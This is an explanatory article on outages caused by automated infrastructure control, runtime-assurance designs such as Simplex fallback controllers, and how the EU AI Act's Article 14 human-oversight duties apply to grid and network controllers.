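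Azure lost the connection at 14:44 UTC, but engineers did not begin to roll back the change until 17:45, according to Barua's *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (2026). The rollback took 41 minutes, and the last Azure services recovered at 19:41.

### Checking the running system

Because an advance check can miss such a case, engineers also check the system as it runs. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) proposes comparing a live cluster's recorded events with a formal specification. Ordinary monitoring shows the events but does not check whether their order was allowed. In the toy race, a specification could require that plan numbers never go down. If the slow Enactor wrote plan 1 after the clean-up, the comparison would raise an alarm while the address still worked. But in the worst order, the deletion immediately follows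 the write, leaving little time to react. The method also checks only the order that occurred, so it cannot replace a search through all the other possible orders.

Many checks made while a network runs are much simpler, and they do harm if they measure the wrong thing. Azure (2026) describes a failure in Sweden on 29 September. Each copy of a service had to reach the service's database to pass its health check. Traffic rose to about 20 times its normal level and used up the available network connections. Although the database stayed healthy throughout, copies that could not open a new connection failed the check and restarted, which left fewer to carry the load. Recovery began more than five and a half hours after the first errors, when engineers removed the remote connection from the check.

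The next day, an Azure update system restarted redundant network gateways one after the other. It marked the first gateway in a pair as healthy before that gateway had loaded its routes, then restarted the second, so some customers had two gateways without routes. An invariant for this system would be that at least one gateway in each pair can carry traffic, but the health check did not measure that. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts to fetch new settings, the gateways went back to their last good stored configuration, and their connections came back.

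### A simple controller in reserve

The gateways' return to an old configuration resembles the Simplex design, which Belter and Głąbowski discuss as a model for network control. Simplex pairs an advanced controller, which nobody can fully verify, with a simpler one that engineers trust. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the simple controller when the advanced one becomes unsafe. This is a form of runtime assurance, since engineers limit the advanced controller instead of proving it correct.

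The decision module has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose a learned program turns mobile cells off to save energy, and the simple controller turns them all back on. Service becomes poor when the load on the remaining cells exceeds 90%. The load rises by at most 3 percentage points a minute, the module measures it once a minute, and cells need two minutes to start. The module must then switch at 81%, because the load can rise by 3 points before the next measurement and by another 6 while the cells start. In general:

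switching point = limit − fastest rise × (time between measurements + recovery time)

The module must also block any command that would by itself push the load past 81%, such as turning off one more cell. If the load could rise by 10 points a minute, the switching point would fall to 60%, and the learned program would save less energy. The guarantee would no longer hold if the load rose faster than the engineers had assumed, as it might when a crowd leaves a stadium.

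Later designs extend the idea. Phan and colleagues use a neural network as the advanced controller and a verified program as its replacement. Mehmood and colleagues give each machine in a group its own assurance mechanism and establish the group's safety by combining these local guarantees.

Finding a safe fallback may be the hardest part for a network. Freezing DynamoDB's addresses would not have helped Northern Virginia, and Waymo's cars blocked intersections while they waited. Engineers have to prove that a fallback is safe in the states where it will take over, which are usually abnormal.

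### Tracking the assumptions behind each decision

A fallback reacts to a dangerous state. Belter and Głąbowski's proposal from September 2026 is meant to act earlier, when the reason for a decision stops being true. Each automatic decision would carry a list of the conditions it depends on, such as:

- the expected state of the network and its spare resources
- valid input data
- no conflicting action by another controller
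- compliance with the operator's policies
- stable links between the components involved

Software would monitor these conditions and re-examine the decision if one of them changed. In the toy race, the slow Enactor's decision depends on the name pointing to a plan older than plan 1. When the fast Enactor wrote plan 3, the software would withdraw that decision before the slow Enactor could act on it. At Azure, permission to isolate path A would depend on path B staying up, so a request to isolate B would either cancel that permission or have to wait.

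The proposal depends on someone listing the right conditions. Engineers can easily leave one out, as Azure's designers did when they assumed that no request would cover a whole data centre. Another controller can also change the network between the moment a condition is confirmed and the moment the system acts on it, as in the original race. Kubernetes avoids this for a single object because its central store rejects an update based on an outdated version. A decision that involves radio equipment, cables and a cloud service has no such common store. The monitoring must also keep up with the fastest mobile-network applications.

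Belter and Głąbowski offer an initial architecture and formal model. The open problems they list include the representation of conditions, the speed of the checks and an experimental evaluation. Nobody has yet shown that the method prevents more failures than it causes by withdrawing decisions unnecessarily.

### Learned controllers and networks with several owners

Anvil's developers can state what the code does at each step and prove that every step leads toward the goal. A neural network's behaviour comes from a large set of learned numbers and rarely divides into steps that a person could reason about this way. Simplex makes a neural-network controller safer but does not prove that it is useful. If the learned energy saver constantly made bad proposals, the simple controller would keep all the cells on, and the operator would save no energy.

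Several controllers that learn at the same time are even harder to check. Belter and Głąbowski cite research showing that each controller's environment keeps changing as the others adapt. Anvil's proof holds only if other controllers eventually stop interfering, and controllers that never stop learning may never meet that condition. Operators could freeze the learned programs between scheduled updates, which would bring the network closer to the conditions that existing proofs cover, but the controllers would adapt more slowly.

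Checking is also harder when different companies own parts of a network, because a company may not let outsiders inspect its software. In Northern Virginia in 2024, a power line's automatic reconnection attempts triggered counters in data centres, and the grid's operators knew too little about those counters. A verifier would have needed a description of both the reconnection system and the counters to find that interaction. Belter and Głąbowski cite a survey that lists the lack of assurance across separately managed domains as a main barrier to fully autonomous networks.

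Owners could instead publish narrow promises about how their equipment behaves. A utility might promise that its attempts to reconnect a line will never cause more than two voltage dips in any minute, and a data centre might promise to stay connected through up to two dips in a minute. An engineer could then prove that reconnection attempts alone will not disconnect the data centre, without seeing either company's software. The proof would hold only while both companies kept their promises, and many protection relays in Spain did not behave as the rules required.

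## Legal duties to keep a person able to intervene

From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee and stop them, making some of the oversight that engineers now provide by choice a legal duty. This duty covers only a small part of the automation in infrastructure. It may apply to a learned program that keeps a power grid in balance, but it would not apply to a fixed script like the one that emptied DynamoDB's address record, even though that failure disrupted services on both sides of the Atlantic.

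### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The system must enable the person assigned to this work to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily
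- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. For a grid controller, a software company might supply a display of recent commands and a switch back to the old controller, and specify that a trained operator must always be on duty. The grid company would then hire and train the operators. A grid company that wrote its own controller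 would have both sets of duties.

A stop button alone is not enough to halt a system safely. Turning off a program that balances a grid leaves the grid unbalanced, so something else has to take over, such as the simple controller in a Simplex design. Article 14 leaves companies to work out which states are safe. It also sets no response time, whereas California gives robotaxi companies 30 seconds to answer first responders.

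The list also doesn't mention how overseers reach the system. In 2021, Facebook's engineers had full authority over their routers but no working connection to them. A regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system they cannot reach, but a provider that worked only from the list might not think of out-of-band access. The duty on automation bias is also limited to awareness. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last experiment, people who missed an agent's errors became more confident in it when they had a better interface, so a warning about bias may not change much.

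### When AI in infrastructure counts as high-risk

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, including use as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission interprets this list. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software.

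The program must first be an AI system, which the Act defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission notes that many automated decision systems do not meet this definition. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, so a load balancer that removes a server after three failed health checks is outside the Act. The boundary is less clear for programs that reason from knowledge encoded by experts, because the preamble counts some of these as AI.

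The program must also be a safety component, a term the EU redefined in July 2026 in a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the new definition, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or automation do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

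Lawmakers worried that the old definition made too many systems high-risk, according to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The preamble also says that the provider determines a system's purpose, which gives providers some influence over how regulators classify their products. Providers have less influence over the second way a system can qualify as high-risk. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that this route can cover systems that seem at first unrelated to safety.

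The Commission's draft is narrower for infrastructure. Under it, a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. The draft's examples include the following.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services and networks | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Optimising a network or predicting its load |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing anything |
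| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Warning a control room that an outage is likely |

The two electricity examples are hard to tell apart. The European Commission explains that the warning system is one precaution among several, that an operator decides what to do, and that a false warning causes no outage. But a system that detects anomalies to support decisions also leaves the decision to an operator, so a provider could probably describe the same product either way.

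The draft also excludes a program that forecasts grid imbalances. The Commission accepts that forecast errors can affect the grid's stability, but considers the link to any harm indirect. This is hard to reconcile with the Omnibus, under which a dangerous failure is enough. The draft came out two months before the Omnibus became law, so the final version may have to address the difference.

The Commission's draft covers only systems used by a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has identified as essential under a separate EU directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small local one. Providers may not know which of their customers are critical entities, because an organisation does not have to reveal its status. The Commission suggests that a critical entity can require compliance in its contract without saying why.

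A company cannot avoid the duties by having a person approve the system's actions. Human involvement matters only under an exemption for limited tasks, such as preparatory work or improving something a person has already done. Splitting the work among several programs or AI agents does not remove the duties either, because the Commission would assess the parts as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

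### A grid controller and an address script

A national grid company might balance supply and demand with a neural network trained on years of measurements. Every few seconds, the network sets how much batteries and power plants produce. It is an AI system because it infers its outputs. The company supplies electricity services, and its government would very probably have identified the company as critical. Whether the network is a safety component is much less certain.

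The Omnibus provides the best argument that it is. A wrong series of commands could black out a region and endanger people who depend on medical equipment at home. The traffic-light example also supports this reading, since both programs act directly on infrastructure that can hurt people when it goes wrong.

However, balancing is part of a grid's normal operation, not an extra layer of protection. The Commission's draft classes a system that detects overweight vehicles on weak bridges as a safety component partly because the bridge can be managed without it, and compares the system to an emergency button. Under the draft, companies should also consider whether a backup could prevent the damage. A grid company could point to its protection relays, but in Spain relays protected individual plants while making the voltage worse for everyone else, so a backup that protects equipment may not protect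 the public.

The draft has no example of a program that balances a grid itself. Under the Omnibus, a grid controller is probably high-risk if its failure could cause a blackout before anything else intervened. It is probably not high-risk if it only chooses the cheapest mix of power plants and a separate controller keeps the frequency stable.

The address script is easier to classify. It is not an AI system, because it reads a plan, compares version numbers and writes records under rules that engineers wrote. Domain name and cloud services are both on the Commission's list of critical digital infrastructure, but that list matters only for AI.

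If the provider replaced the script with a learned program that chose the addresses, the program would now be an AI system. But the draft excludes network optimisation, and the immediate harm would be lost service, not physical damage. Opponents could reply that outages can hurt people, as when British hospitals cancelled operations during Microsoft's outage. The Commission would probably consider that link too indirect, as it did with the imbalance forecasts. A fire alarm controller in a data centre could therefore be high-risk even if the program that keeps the whole region reachable was not.

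This result makes sense for a law about AI, because fixed rules are easier to inspect and can sometimes be proved correct. But people also need to be able to switch off a fixed script, as Amazon's engineers had to do in every region. Other rules, such as the grid connection rules for protection relays, cover some fixed automation.

### The dates after the Omnibus

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and a year later for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to the European Commission. The Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU attributed the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and national supervision. The grid controller falls under Annex III, so if it is high-risk, Article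 14 applies to it from 2 December 2027.

The later date would matter for some AI inside equipment. Software in a mobile base station, for example, could come under the product rules for radio equipment. But the Omnibus excludes from the high-risk category products that need outside assessment only because of risks that do not affect health and safety, such as radio interference. Most programs that adjust mobile cells would therefore probably not count as high-risk.

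The new paragraphs on optimisation and dangerous failures also take effect on 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. If so, grid companies will have to comply eight months before those paragraphs take effect. The gap may make little difference, because the definition of a safety component itself covers dangerous failures.

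The Act applies to a system already in service before a cut-off date only if the system's design later changes significantly. The Commission's May draft still gave 2 August 2026 as the cut-off. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A grid company that retrains its controller every month will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

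### Advice for operators of physical equipment

In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, Australia's cyber agency and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and power line switches. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions that affect safety, and warn against leaving such decisions to language models. They also advise planning for the AI to fail, so that staff can bypass it and continue with conventional or manual control.

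This guidance is not legally binding, but it applies more widely than Article 14 in one respect, because an operator can follow it without first deciding whether its system is a safety component or its company a critical entity. It is also more direct about fallback, which Article 14 covers only in the phrase about a safe state. Neither would have covered the address script, which contains no AI and controls no physical equipment.

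### Oversight at machine speed

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's approach appears ill-suited to AI agents intended to operate largely without people. Their article is about agents, but the problem is worse for a grid controller that issues commands faster than a person can check them. Suppose the controller issues a command every four seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to check one. Seven or eight people would have to be checking commands at any moment, day and night. Each approval would also arrive 26 seconds after the next command was due, when the grid had already changed.

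Nobody can oversee this controller by approving every decision it makes. A law that required such approval would either rule out fast controllers or lead people to approve decisions without reading them.

People can oversee the controller instead of each command. Engineers can limit in advance how far one command may change a power plant's output. Operators can monitor the controller's performance over minutes and hours. Software can switch to a simpler controller when a measurement crosses a set limit, and an operator can make the same switch by hand.

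Much of Article 14's wording supports this reply. It requires oversight while the system is in use and does not mention approval of each output. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider may build all of them into the system. The listed abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 requires approval before action only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two people must then separately confirm the match, with some exceptions. This rule would be largely unnecessary if the general duty required a person to approve every output.

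The wording also requires people to oversee the system during use, so a company cannot set safe limits before installation and then leave the controller unattended. A person must be able to stop the system even if it has an automatic stop condition. The overseer must also be able to override or reverse an output in any particular situation. An operator can reverse an instruction to a battery, but this does not undo a blackout that the instruction has already caused.

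Article 14 therefore seems to permit oversight through limits, monitoring and stop conditions, provided that they leave a person enough time to act. For example, the limits might ensure that even the worst series of commands would take ten minutes to endanger the grid. If operators in drills recognise the problem and switch controllers within six minutes, a person can stop the controller before it does serious harm. If the limits allowed the same damage in 22 seconds, the time between the first large disconnection in Spain and the loss of synchronism, the controller could have a stop button and still not be under effective oversight.

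No court has yet decided what "effectively" means for a controller this fast. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on complying with the requirements for high-risk systems, and the technical standards are late. For now, timed drills may be the best evidence a grid company can offer, especially if they include faults its operators have not seen before.
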